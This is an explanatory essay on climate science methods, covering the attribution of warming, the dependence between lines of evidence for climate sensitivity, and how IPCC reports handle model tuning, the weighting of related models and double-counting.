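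The IPCC estimates that internal variability likely contributed between −0.2 and +0.2 °C to the temperature change from the late nineteenth century to 2010–2019. If people caused less than half of the roughly 1.1 °C of warming, other factors must have contributed more than 0.5 °C. Gavin Schmidt used the IPCC's 2013 range for human-caused warming to calculate that there was less than a 0.02% chance that the human share was below half. But he assumed that the range was the middle 66% of a bell curve, so his calculation can't be used to answer objections to how scientists arrived at the range.

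A more direct check is to replace the variability simulated by climate models with statistical descriptions of variability. Imbers and others did this in 2014 using several such descriptions, some of which allowed for long-lasting swings. The IPCC reports that their results supported earlier conclusions about global temperature, though the researchers also recommended a wider variety of tests.

Ross McKitrick, a critic of the hockey stick, objected in 2021 to the method's statistics. He criticized a 1999 paper by Myles Allen and Simon Tett that had shaped later fingerprint studies. Allen and Tett had claimed that their regression met the conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, which would make its estimates correct on average and as precise as possible. McKitrick replied that they had left out one of the conditions, and that their check on the unexplained part of the record did not show that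 the regression was sound.

The missing condition is that whatever the fingerprints don't explain must be unrelated to them. If an omitted cause of warming had grown alongside greenhouse gases, the estimated greenhouse weight would include its effect and be too high.

Hanyue Chen, Song Xi Chen and Mu Mu replied with a statistical review. They concluded that the method survives much of the criticism if the simulated variability is independent of the observations and is a good guide to real climate variability. If only the second condition fails, the weights are still correct on average under ordinary assumptions, but no longer as precise as possible. They also defended the check as a valid comparison between simulated and real variability. Their reply answers many of McKitrick's mathematical points, but because both conditions depend on climate models, it does not settle Katzav's question.

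### What remains without global climate models?

In 1938, long before computer models of the climate, the engineer Guy Callendar argued that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was already warming the planet. He proposed that temperatures over the next twenty years would provide valuable evidence (quoted in Vezér 2016, *Computer models and the evidence of anthropogenic climate change*). Those temperatures would have been a misleading test, because warming slowed from 1941 to 1975. To use the temperature record without a climate model, researchers have to allow for everything besides carbon dioxide that affected temperatures.

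Chris Folland and others did this in 2018 with a regression on measured or estimated causes instead of simulated fingerprints. Parker gives one of their equations for global temperature in a given month:

temperature = −0.0595 + 0.2802 GA + 0.0617 ENSO + 0.0457 TSI + 0.0441 VOLC + 0.0219 AO + 0.0172 AMO

GA is the combined forcing from greenhouse gases and aerosols, TSI is the sun's output and VOLC is volcanic activity. ENSO, AO and AMO are internal fluctuations centred on the tropical Pacific, the Arctic and the Atlantic. The coefficients are roughly comparable because each quantity is in normalised units. The coefficient for GA, the human factor, is more than four times as large as the next largest.

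Folland and others generated many such equations to allow for uncertainty in the data, and the average of their results closely reproduced temperatures from 1891 to 2015. They also left out each of three periods of slow warming (1896–1910, 1941–1975 and 1998–2013), refitted the equations to the remaining years and predicted the omitted temperatures. The predictions were generally good. This is better evidence than the fit to the whole record, because the researchers had not used the omitted temperatures to set the coefficients.

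The regression does not use simulated patterns or simulated variability, but it has other weaknesses. Any influence that rose steadily over the century could have a large coefficient, so scientists still need radiation physics to explain why greenhouse gases should be the cause. The Atlantic index comes from sea surface temperatures, which are part of the global temperature that the equation is meant to explain, and human activity may have affected the index. The regression also cannot separate the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols, because it combines them into one quantity.

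Ocean heat provides a different kind of evidence. The IPCC reports that internal variability over decades mainly moves heat within the climate system and has little effect on the exchange of energy with space. The ocean as a whole gained a large amount of heat, and kept gaining it while surface warming slowed between 1998 and 2012. If the surface had warmed because heat came up from the deep ocean, the ocean as a whole should have lost heat.

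The ocean's heat gain is a strong reason to doubt that internal variability caused most of the warming. This argument still depends partly on models, because simulations supply some of the evidence that internal variability has little effect on Earth's energy exchange with space. Ocean heat also cannot show which forcing was responsible, since a brighter sun would warm the ocean too.

Temperatures in the upper atmosphere help answer that question. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface and cool the stratosphere. Their model was a single column of air governed mainly by radiation and vertical mixing, without the simulated winds and ocean currents of later models. They made the prediction more than a decade before satellites began continuously recording stratospheric temperatures.

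The stratosphere has cooled since then, partly because of greenhouse gases and partly because of the loss of ozone, which absorbs sunlight. Ozone loss was the main cause of cooling in the lower stratosphere from 1979 to the mid-1990s, but greenhouse gases matter more higher up. One study found that human influences cooled the upper stratosphere by about 2 to 3 °C between 1979 and 2015, and attributed two thirds of this to greenhouse gases and one third to ozone loss. Those shares depend on models because it was a fingerprint study. The observation that the upper stratosphere cooled while the surface warmed doesn't depend on models, and it still counts against the sun as the main cause of the warming.

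Benjamin Santer and others argued in 2025 that scientists with modern instruments could have detected human-caused cooling of the stratosphere by about 1885. They took both the cooling and the background variability from climate models. Their result shows how clearly the cooling stands out from that variability in simulations, but adds no new measurement of the real atmosphere.

### When one assumption fails

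Imperfect models can still contribute to a well-supported conclusion. Vezér argues that the evidence for human-caused warming is strong, meaning the evidence would be unlikely if humans were not causing the warming, and also secure in Staley's sense. His reason is that each line of evidence is imperfect in a different way.

Vezér also responds to two of Parker's doubts about security. The first is that if each model result provides only weak evidence, a backup result secures only weak evidence. Vezér replies that many independent results would be unlikely to agree if the hypothesis were false, so together they provide stronger evidence than any one of them. The second is that a model's result may not support a prediction at all when so little is known about the model's reliability. Vezér thinks this depends on the question, because scientists studying the causes of past warming can compare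 models with many observations, including reconstructions of past climates, but they cannot do this for the distant future.

His second reply is stronger than his first. The studies he cites do use models of different complexity, but related models or shared forcing histories can make the studies likely to agree even if their result is wrong. Evidence that does not use those models does more to make the case secure. If every global climate model understated internal variability, the fingerprint studies would overstate the certainty of their results, but the ocean's heat gain would still be evidence against internal variability as the main cause. If the ocean measurements were wrong, Folland and others' regression would still give human forcing the largest role.

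The estimate of warming from greenhouse gases alone is much less secure. The regression combines greenhouse gases with aerosols, and the ocean's heat gain reflects their net effect. Stratospheric cooling indicates that greenhouse gases are having an effect, but it doesn't show how much surface warming aerosols have offset. The forcing-based estimate separates the two but requires an estimate of aerosol forcing, which is also one of the main uncertainties in the fingerprint studies.

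## Are the estimates of climate sensitivity independent of one another?

Estimates of climate sensitivity are only partly independent. They use different observations, but researchers interpret them all with climate models, and some estimates share uncertain figures for forcing. The influential 2020 paper "An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" multiplied the likelihoods from each line together as if the lines were independent. Allowing for the shared error it considered most worrying changed the result only slightly. Stronger dependence would mainly raise the upper limit on sensitivity and would do little to make a very low sensitivity plausible.

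### Early proposals

James Annan and Julia Hargreaves argued in 2006 that many studies overestimated the probability of very high sensitivities because each used only part of the evidence. If one line of evidence shows that sensitivity is above 3 °C, and another that it is below 4 °C, the two together give a narrower range than either alone. Annan and Hargreaves combined evidence from thermometers and past climates, and put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at less than 5%.

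In 2016, Bjorn Stevens and others proposed testing very low and very high sensitivities by listing everything that would have to be true for each to fit the evidence. They called each list a storyline. If sensitivity is above 4.5 °C, for example, clouds must amplify warming more than studies suggest, and scientists must have misjudged both the recent past and the last ice age. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of such methods, notes that they narrow the range only if the sources of evidence are independent and agree. A storyline that requires three unrelated mistakes is much less plausible than one in which a single mistake explains everything.

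### Multiplying the evidence

The 2020 assessment followed this approach and added a calculation. In it, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, estimated the feedback f, the extra energy lost to space per degree of warming. Sensitivity is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, here about 4.0 watts per square metre, divided by f. They used three lines of evidence:

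- **Process studies** examine how clouds, water vapour, ice and other parts of the climate respond to warming. Adding up six separate feedbacks gave an f of 1.30, with a standard error of 0.44.
- **The instrumental record** gives the warming so far, which researchers compare with the forcing and with the energy that the planet is still gaining.
- **Past climates** show how temperature responded to earlier changes in forcing. The two main periods were the coldest stage of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about 3 million years ago.

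For each possible value of f, they calculated how probable the evidence would be if that value were correct. They then combined the three lines:

P(f | all evidence) ∝ P(f | process studies) × P(instrumental record | f) × P(past climates | f)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The multiplication is correct if the lines of evidence are conditionally independent. Sherwood and colleagues give the example that learning the true aerosol forcing of the past century should not change how anyone interprets the evidence from process studies or past climates.

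They also compare the problem to combining readings from two thermometers from the same manufacturer. How much the second reading adds depends on what causes the errors.

The calculation gave a median sensitivity of 3.1 °C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. These figures describe the response during the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. In long simulations, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide averaged about 6% higher.

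### What the estimates share

A shared input adds uncertainty only if an error in it would push the estimates in the same direction. If the error would raise one estimate and lower another, its effects partly cancel when researchers combine the estimates. Sherwood and colleagues looked for both kinds of shared input.

| Shared input | Where it enters | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide | All three lines | Opposite for the instrumental record and past climates |
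| Aerosol forcing | Instrumental record; dust in the ice age | Probably opposite |
| Expected pattern of ocean warming | Instrumental record and process studies | Same direction |
| Climate models in general | All three lines | Depends on which part of the model is wrong |

Round numbers illustrate the first row. Suppose carbon dioxide has added 2.0 watts per square metre since pre-industrial times, and aerosols and the planet's remaining energy gain together offset 0.8. If the world has warmed by 1 °C, f is 1.2 and sensitivity is 3.3 °C. If carbon dioxide is 10% stronger, f is 1.4, the forcing from a doubling rises from 4.0 to 4.4, and sensitivity falls to 3.1 °C. For the ice age, suppose low carbon dioxide reduced the forcing by 2 watts, large ice sheets reduced it by 6, and the planet cooled by 5 °C. The same 10% change would then raise the estimated sensitivity from 2.5 to 2.7 °C. The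 uncertainty in the forcing from a doubling is also small, at about 0.3 watts in 4.0.

The effect of aerosols is far more uncertain. Sherwood and colleagues used a total forcing for the instrumental record of anywhere from about zero to 2.7 watts per square metre, and the range is that wide mostly because of aerosols. Weaker aerosol cooling would lower the estimate from the instrumental record. But if ice-age dust also cooled less than expected, the ice-age forcing was smaller, so the same cooling implies a higher sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues doubted that such errors would always cancel, so they also calculated extreme cases in which the errors fully reinforced or opposed each other, and found that the final range changed only modestly.

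They also avoided estimates of aerosol forcing that researchers had adjusted to fit past warming, because including them would have meant using the temperature record twice. For the same reason, they based cloud feedbacks on satellite observations and detailed cloud simulations as well as on climate models, which modellers may have tuned to past warming.

### The pattern effect

They were most concerned about one shared input, the pattern effect. When the western tropical Pacific warms, the air above it carries the heat high into the atmosphere and across the tropics. This makes the lower atmosphere more stable, so more low cloud forms and reflects more sunlight. When the eastern Pacific warms, the heat stays near the surface and low cloud breaks up. Warming in the west therefore makes Earth lose much more energy than the same warming in the east.

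Since the nineteenth century, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed less than most other places. Climate models predict that these regions will eventually catch up. If so, clouds have been holding back warming temporarily, and estimates of sensitivity from the instrumental record alone are too low. Sherwood and colleagues corrected for this by reducing the f from the instrumental record by 0.5 ± 0.3.

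Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, calculate that this correction lowers the most likely f from 1.53 to 1.0, which raises sensitivity from 2.6 to 4.0 °C with a forcing of 4.0. They add that the correction came from simulations using a sea surface temperature dataset that gives a larger pattern effect than others, so it may be too large and its uncertainty range too narrow. Sherwood and colleagues used models that simulate their own oceans and got a correction of only about 0.2, and a most likely sensitivity of 2.9 °C.

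The correction also assumes that the models are right about the oceans' eventual response, although they don't fully reproduce the pattern observed so far. Natural fluctuations may explain the mismatch. But if uneven warming is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the correction is too large and makes the estimate of sensitivity too high. The process studies would probably overestimate sensitivity too, because they assume the same even warming when estimating how low clouds will respond.

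### What a correlation does to the range

Suppose three estimates of f each give 1.3, with a standard error of 0.4, and the forcing is 4.0. The best estimate of sensitivity is 4.0/1.3, or 3.1 °C, whether or not the estimates' errors are independent. If they are independent, the standard error of the average falls to 0.4/√3, or 0.23. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.33, so the three estimates together are as precise as 1.5 independent ones.

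| Correlation between errors | Range within one standard error (°C) | 90% range (°C) | Chance of more than 4.5 °C | Chance of less than 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6–3.7 | 2.4–4.3 | 4% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.5–4.1 | 2.2–5.2 | 10% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.4–4.4 | 2.0–6.2 | 15% | 0.03% |

The last three columns assume that errors in f follow a bell curve. If all three estimates were copies of one another, the lower end of the 90% range would fall by only 0.3 °C, but the upper end would rise by 1.9 °C.

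The difference arises because sensitivity is a forcing divided by f, so when f is small, a slight change in it changes the result a lot. Lowering f by 0.41 raises sensitivity from 3.1 to 4.5 °C, but f would have to rise by 1.37, more than doubling, for sensitivity to fall to 1.5 °C. A shared error of 0.41 is quite possible, while an error of 1.37 would require the three lines to be badly wrong together.

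### How much the published range depends on independence

Sherwood and colleagues tested the pattern effect by giving the instrumental and process estimates a common error of 0.21 in f. The 90% range from those two lines alone widened slightly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because most of the uncertainty in each estimate was still separate. A common error of that size gives the two estimates a correlation of about 0.18, well below the 0.5 in the example.

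The correlation of 0.21 rests on a judgement that half of the variance in the pattern correction comes from uncertainty about how the oceans will warm. If all of it did, the correlation would be about 0.37. The test also treated the common error as equally likely to be in either direction, but the mistake that Sherwood and colleagues had in mind would make both estimates of sensitivity too high. If they are right to worry about it, the whole range should move down, but not very far, since the most likely sensitivity from the instrumental record is about 2.5 °C even without a pattern correction.

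In a more drastic test, they removed each line of evidence in turn:

| Evidence used | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process studies | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the instrumental record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the past warm period | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without any past climate | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |

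Sherwood and colleagues treat the results of leaving out one line of evidence as a generous limit on how much dependence between any two lines could matter. If one line merely repeated another, leaving it out would remove the repetition. This reasoning works for two lines, but the calculation still multiplies the remaining lines as if they were independent, so the table cannot show the effect of an error they all share.

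The lower limit also depends less on combining the lines of evidence. Sherwood and colleagues found a sensitivity below 2 °C hard to reconcile with any of the three lines taken separately. The case against a very high sensitivity depends more on evidence from the ice age and on combining the lines. Removing the evidence from both past climates raises the upper end of the 90% range by 1.7 °C but reduces the lower end by only 0.1 °C.

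The choice of starting probabilities also affects mainly the upper limit. Sherwood and colleagues treated all values of f as equally probable before looking at the evidence. This gives high sensitivities a low starting probability, because each extra degree of sensitivity corresponds to a smaller and smaller change in f. When they instead treated all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally probable at the start, the 90% range became 2.4 to 5.7 °C.

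### A lower estimate from the same lines of evidence

Nicholas Lewis, who has published several studies of climate sensitivity, reanalysed the assessment in 2022 and got a median of only 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C. He replaced the starting probabilities with ones computed from a mathematical rule, corrected what he considered an error in how Sherwood and colleagues had calculated likelihoods, and changed some of the inputs. According to the preprint of a comment he published in 2025, the error had led to underestimates because it made high sensitivities look less likely than they should have. Correcting it would raise the result, so the lower median must come from his other changes.

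Sherwood and Chris Forest disputed several parts of this reanalysis in a 2024 opinion article, which asked whether scientists had really narrowed the uncertainty. Lewis replied in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”* (2025). He says they had claimed that he used the instrumental record to rule out a high sensitivity, which he denied, and he maintained that the errors he had corrected were real. In a critical response on Skeptical Science, the physicist Ken Rice found the 2020 assessment's results reasonable and saw little evidence for a sensitivity below 2 °C.

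Lewis's dispute with the 2020 assessment is mainly about inputs and methods, rather than independence. In *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research*, Lewis (2025) explains that he combined the same kinds of evidence as the assessment, namely process studies, the instrumental record and the same two past periods, so his result is no better protected against a shared error. But his median differs from the assessment's by almost 1 °C, whereas removing any one line of evidence from the 2020 calculation moved the median by at most 0.2 °C. For the central estimate, the choice of inputs and methods seems to matter more than the dependencies tested so far.

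### Disagreement that looks like precision

Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, draw a similar lesson about inputs by comparing two estimates of ice age conditions. The 2020 assessment estimated 5 °C of cooling from a forcing of 8.4 watts per square metre. Jessica Tierney and colleagues, who combined proxies with model output, estimated 6.1 °C from about 6.8 watts. Dividing forcing by cooling gives an f of 1.7 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, which correspond to sensitivities of 2.4 and 3.6 °C.

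Marvel and Webb note that the second temperature estimate may be too cold and too precise because the blending used a single climate model. Some of the ice-age forcings and the pattern correction for the instrumental record also come from models, so the two lines of evidence may agree partly because both rely on models.

Multiplying likelihoods can also hide disagreement. Suppose one line gives an f of 1.0 and another gives 1.8, each with a standard error of 0.2. These values imply sensitivities of 4.0 and 2.2 °C. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives an f of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.14, or a sensitivity of about 2.6 to 3.2 °C. The standard error would be the same if both lines had given 1.4. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem, and ask whether two lines that barely overlap are measuring the same thing.

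One possible explanation is that feedbacks were different in a colder world. Marvel and Webb compared a formula that allows for this with one that doesn't. The evidence was 1.33 times as probable under the more flexible formula when they used the 2020 assessment's ice-age figures, and 0.93 times as probable when they used Tierney and colleagues' figures. Neither ratio is far enough from 1 to show whether feedbacks differed.

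They recommend that future assessments choose their formulas in advance, ask experts to state their starting beliefs as probabilities, and combine published estimates using a method that allows for differences between studies beyond random error. For the ice-age cooling, this method gave a 90% range of 4.8 to 5.9 °C. A method based on the assumption that every study measured the same value, with only random error, gave a much narrower range of 4.5 to 4.8 °C.

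This method improves how assessments handle disagreement, but it still treats each study's departure from the overall average as independent of the others. Most of the ice-age estimates in Marvel and Webb's list come from model simulations reported in a single paper, and the list also includes the 2020 assessment's own figure, which came from reviewing earlier studies. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a group would have to decide how these entries are related before averaging them.

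### Which inputs newer studies change

Recent work has revised some of the shared inputs. In 2023, Angshuman Modak and Thorsten Mauritsen showed how much the pattern correction depends on the choice of sea surface temperature data. A smaller correction would lower the estimate from the instrumental record. In 2024, Vincent Cooper and others reported that the ice age had its own pattern effect, and that accounting for it lowers estimates of sensitivity. The 2020 assessment had left out this effect because it lacked reliable maps of past temperatures. Including it may make the ice-age estimate more accurate, but two lines of evidence now need a pattern correction from climate models. If the models misjudge how clouds respond to ocean temperatures, both corrections could be wrong.

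*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) changes the process evidence instead, using the share of cloud that consists of ice. Clouds that turn from ice to liquid as the world warms reflect more sunlight, which offsets some of the warming. The observation does not depend on past temperatures or aerosol forcing, but researchers still need climate models to work out what it implies for sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues weren't sure that a related type of evidence, which uses a present-day observation to choose among models, was independent of the rest, so they left it out of their main calculation. When they added it as a test, their 66% range rose by only 0.1 °C, to 2.7–4.0 °C.

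## How far have IPCC assessments taken the dependencies into account?

The IPCC has dealt with the dependencies more openly in each report since 2007. In 2021 it reported how many modelling groups tune their models to past warming, and it stopped treating models' climate sensitivities as a separate line of evidence. But it still gives related models equal weight in most projections, and it uses judgement rather than calculation to decide how much to allow for overlap between lines of evidence.

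### Disclosure of tuning

The IPCC (2007) considered tuning a model justified under two conditions. Modellers had to keep each adjustable number within the range that observations allow. The observations used to evaluate the model also had to have more independent features than the model had adjustable numbers. Otherwise, modellers might be able to match every feature even if the physics were wrong. The IPCC believed that most models met the second condition, but said that no study had formally addressed the question.

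In the same passage, the IPCC stated that a match with an observation used for tuning cannot build confidence in a model. It added that a model closely tuned to certain key observations may still predict better than a similar model tuned less closely. The two statements are compatible if tuning helps modellers find good settings without showing that the rest of the model is sound.

RealClimate later commented that IPCC reports had discussed tuning, "but not in much depth". In 2013, the fifth assessment included a box on tuning in *Evaluation of Climate Models*. The box noted that different combinations of settings can produce equally plausible models, so the need for tuning may add to the uncertainty.

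The box told readers not to evaluate a model on the quantities used to tune it. But it acknowledged that, with very few exceptions, modelling centres did not routinely describe their tuning in detail, so a complete list of the quantities a model was tuned to match was generally unavailable. Readers therefore often couldn't tell which matches with observations to discount. *Evaluation of Climate Models*, a presentation by Flato and Marotzke to the group that organised CMIP5, listed tuning and model documentation among the issues that the chapter's author team had faced.

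In a box on model tuning, the IPCC defended the models by pointing out that modellers tune them to a few global averages, not to a particular future. It added that all the models that plausibly reproduce the past warm significantly when greenhouse gases increase, as expected from physics. This is a good argument that the world will warm, but a weaker one about how much, since the sensitivities of the CMIP5 models ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C. Modellers can influence a projection without aiming at a particular future, by trading sensitivity against aerosol cooling to match past warming. The box did not discuss past warming as a possible tuning target.

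By 2021, the modelling groups in CMIP6 were describing their tuning in a public database. Chen and colleagues report that 23 of 29 groups said they did not tune to the observed trends of the historical period, and 25 of 29 said they did not tune to climate sensitivity. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is an "emergent" property of most models, meaning that it results from the model's formulas and nobody chose it. They call it an open question whether modellers should tune to long-term trends.

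These figures are an improvement on 2013, but they probably understate the influence of past warming on the models. A group can truthfully report that it did not tune its model to the trend even if it redesigned part of the model because it simulated the twentieth century poorly.

In Chapter 7 of its 2021 report, which covers climate sensitivity, the IPCC acknowledges that the full history of a model's development could include decisions influenced by past warming. It adds that modelling groups may retune or discard a model that gives unusual results, and so change its sensitivity "whether intentionally or not". This is hard to reconcile with the confidence expressed in Chapter 1 that sensitivity is emergent in most models.

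The IPCC's own reports can also influence the models. Schmidt and colleagues found that one model's limit on aerosol cooling came from the 2013 report, so its results are not independent evidence for that report's judgement in a later assessment.

### Equal votes for related models

In 2013, the IPCC wrote that there was no direct way to turn a model's past performance into a confident statement about its projections, and no universal strategy for weighting models by how well they had simulated the past. In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave more attention to models' shared ancestry. They cite a 2018 study by Julien Boé, which found that the more components two models share, the more similar their simulations are, and they write that best estimates based on many models need to account for this similarity.

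For most projections, however, the 2021 report did not account for dependencies among models. It usually took one simulation from each model and found the range containing the middle 90% of the results. Using one simulation per model prevents a group from gaining influence by submitting fifty runs, but two nearly identical models with different names still count twice.

Chen and colleagues explain that there was no robust, universal method for weighting models. Measures of independence based on models' output change with the variable, region and period chosen. In one study, a set of models picked for good performance sometimes did worse than a random selection. The family tree that Kuma and colleagues used for weighting came out in 2022, too late for the report.

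The IPCC instead made a general allowance for error by calling the middle 90% of model results only a "likely" range, meaning one with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. Suppose the middle 90% of models project between 2 and 4 °C of warming. If the true value has only a 66% chance of being in that range and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is 1.7 times that of the models. The range with a 90% chance of containing the true value is then about 1.3 to 4.7 °C.

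That is a substantial allowance, but it has to cover every kind of error, including processes that all the models omit. If a large family of models has unusually high sensitivity, it pulls the average upwards, and widening the range does not correct this. Weighting models by ancestry can correct it, and doing so removed most of the difference in average sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using models more modestly, to show changes that scientists can't yet rule out. A model may be good enough for this even if nobody knows whether it can predict a region's rainfall accurately. Models used this way don't have to be independent, because each one only adds a possibility, and agreement between them isn't counted as evidence. But the IPCC also assigns probabilities to its ranges, and to justify them it needs some reason to think that the spread of the models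 reflects the real uncertainty.

The 2013 report made an exception to equal weighting for Arctic sea ice, using only a few models that had passed a performance test. The 2021 report made a larger exception for global temperature. Parker sees climate science starting to move away from model democracy, and thinks the new weighting methods fit the view that scientists should judge a model by its fitness for a particular purpose. On that view, weights that work well for global temperature may work poorly for rainfall.

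### Simulated sensitivities lose their separate status

Up to its third assessment, in 2001, the IPCC estimated the real climate's sensitivity mainly from the sensitivities of climate models. From 2007 it also used evidence from past warming and past climates. Model sensitivities still contributed directly to its range in 2013, but the IPCC excluded them in 2021.

The main reason for not counting the models' climate sensitivities as a separate line of evidence was that doing so would have used much of the same information twice. Models already contribute to the other lines of evidence. Scientists use them to estimate some past forcings, to convert local temperatures from proxies into global ones, and to work out how feedbacks change as the pattern of ocean warming changes. They also use models for several of the individual feedbacks, though they rely mainly on other evidence for clouds.

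The IPCC gave other reasons too, describing models as "families of models with interdependencies" that might share a systematic error. It also noted that decades of development had not brought the models' sensitivities closer together, and that the spread was wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5.

The decision removed one clear case of double-counting, but the assessment still depends on models. The IPCC writes that models support all four lines it kept: process studies, the instrumental record, past climates and emergent constraints. An error that many models share could therefore affect every line, though not necessarily by the same amount or in the same direction.

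### Emergent constraints

An emergent constraint is a relation, found across many models, between something scientists can observe and something they want to predict. For example, models with higher sensitivity tend to show more warming since the 1970s. Suppose the relation across models is:

sensitivity = 0.5 + 4 × warming since the 1970s

If the observed warming is 0.6 °C, the estimated sensitivity is 2.9 °C. The equation used to estimate sensitivity from warming comes entirely from models. If the models all leave out a feedback that matters only in the long run, the equation will be wrong even if the warming is measured accurately.

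The IPCC recognised that researchers can find thousands of statistically significant relations by chance in so much model output, so a constraint also needs a physical explanation. It also recognised that some results depend on the set of models used. For example, one constraint based on year-to-year fluctuations in global temperature gave a climate sensitivity of 2.8 °C with CMIP5 models and 3.7 °C with CMIP6 models.

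The IPCC set aside constraints on climate sensitivity based on specific processes such as low clouds, because they assume that models get every other feedback right. Many of these constraints gave estimates of 3.5 to 4 °C. The seven studies the IPCC kept used global or near-global measures, and their best estimates ranged from 2.4 to 3.3 °C.

Several of the constraints seemed nearly independent, so the IPCC considered whether combining them would provide very strong evidence. It decided not to combine them because many of the studies reuse the same models and the methods were still immature. Instead, it widened the uncertainty and gave a very likely range of 1.5 to 5 °C.

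Two of the seven studies show why this was sensible. Diego Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Thorsten Mauritsen used CMIP5 models and warming since the 1970s to get a 90% range of 1.72 to 4.12 °C. Femke Nijsse and others did the same with CMIP6 models and got 1.5 to 4.0 °C. Multiplying the two results as if they were independent, with roughly bell-shaped uncertainties, would narrow the range to about 1.9 to 3.6 °C. But both studies rely on much the same observed warming and on successive generations of related models. The second study confirmed the first, as the IPCC writes, in that it found the same relation in newer models, but it added little information about the real climate.

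### Combining the lines by judgement

The IPCC gave the following estimates of climate sensitivity for each line of evidence in 2021. Some are limits on one side only.

| Line of evidence | Central estimate (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process studies | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 |
| Instrumental record | 2.5–3.5 | Above 2.2 | Above 1.8 |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4 | Below 4.5 | Above 1.5 |
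| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | None given | 1.5–5.0 |
| Combined | 3 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.0–5.0 |

The IPCC derived the combined range by first choosing the very likely limits, rounded to the nearest half degree, rather than by multiplying likelihoods. It found broad support for the lower limit of 2 °C, and took the upper limit of 5 °C from emergent constraints. It then placed each likely limit about halfway between the best estimate of 3 °C and the very likely limit, which gave 2.5 °C and 4 °C.

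The IPCC justified combining the lines of evidence on the principle that if one line makes a value very improbable, the value remains improbable when another line can't rule it out. It added that this applies even when the lines are partly dependent, and that the combined range will be close to the narrowest individual range. The principle avoids the false precision of multiplying dependent estimates, but it requires the narrowest range to be trustworthy.

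The IPCC acknowledges that emergent constraints, a new line of evidence, reuse information from the other three, which is a concern for the upper limit on climate sensitivity. As a check, it notes that Sherwood and colleagues combined the other lines statistically and also got an upper limit close to 5 °C. But their main calculation treated those lines as independent, and a shared error would mostly raise the upper limit. The IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper end of its very likely range and said that it couldn't rule out a sensitivity above 5 °C. It had high confidence in the rest of the assessment.

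The IPCC was more cautious about the transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Its very likely ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 °C from process studies, 1.3 to 2.7 °C from the instrumental record and 1.1 to 2.3 °C from emergent constraints. Treating these as independent bell curves around the IPCC's central values gives a 90% range of about 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The IPCC called that range only likely, and gave 1.2 to 2.4 °C as very likely. It said it combined the lines conservatively because some of them depend on each other. Its very likely range is as wide as the one from emergent constraints alone, so combining the lines added no precision.

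It also made a small correction for dependence in its evidence from past climates. It averaged the studies of the last ice age and those of much older warm periods separately, then averaged the two results, which stops a heavily studied period from dominating. The result was 3.4 °C, little different from the 3.3 °C given by a plain average of the studies that had considered several sources of uncertainty.

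The IPCC considered whether to widen its sensitivity range to allow for unknown errors. It decided not to, because all the lines were unlikely to be biased together and the result did not depend on any single line. Neither reason covers an error that affects two or three lines, which the pattern effect could cause. Sherwood and colleagues' test suggests that such an error would change the range only modestly, but the IPCC did not report a similar test of its own range.

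The IPCC does not formally combine the lines of evidence on the causes of past warming, and Parker gives their interdependence as one reason. Users of a formula would have to state how strongly each pair of lines is related, but if they set every correlation to zero, the result would look more exact than a judgement without being more reliable.

### Does the temperature record count twice in projections?

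For global temperature, the 2021 report used observed warming to constrain the model projections, giving less weight to models that had warmed too fast, rather than relying on the raw range. Chen and colleagues explain that the report also used its assessed range of climate sensitivity, converting it into future temperatures with a two-layer model.

The constraint may use the temperature record twice. A group that tuned its model to past warming has already used the record to choose among versions of that model. If the IPCC then uses the record to choose among the published models, it treats some of the same evidence as new.

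In a simple example, using the record twice would make the final range about a quarter too narrow. Suppose that, without any tuning to the record, the models' projections for some future year would have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the record, used through the constraint, gives an estimate of that year's temperature with a standard error of 0.5 °C. Combining the two correctly gives a standard error of 0.45 °C. If every group had already made full use of the record, the published projections would have a standard deviation of 0.45 °C, and applying the record again would reduce it to 0.33 °C.

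If only 6 of 29 groups had tuned this way, the published projections would have a standard deviation of about 0.91 °C and the final result would be 0.44 °C, almost exactly right. Chen and colleagues counted the groups that said they did not tune to historical trends, which left six. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because past warming can also influence models indirectly.

A second defence is that the most useful part of the record is the warming since the 1970s, when aerosol cooling could less easily mask a high climate sensitivity. According to the IPCC, high-sensitivity models generally warm more than the real world did over that period. If tuning had already fitted the models so closely to the record that it could no longer test them, they would not show this excess warming.

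The record of past warming also enters the projections through the assessed climate sensitivity, which is partly based on it. When two estimates share the same data, multiplying their likelihoods as though they were independent makes the range falsely narrow, but averaging the estimates does not.

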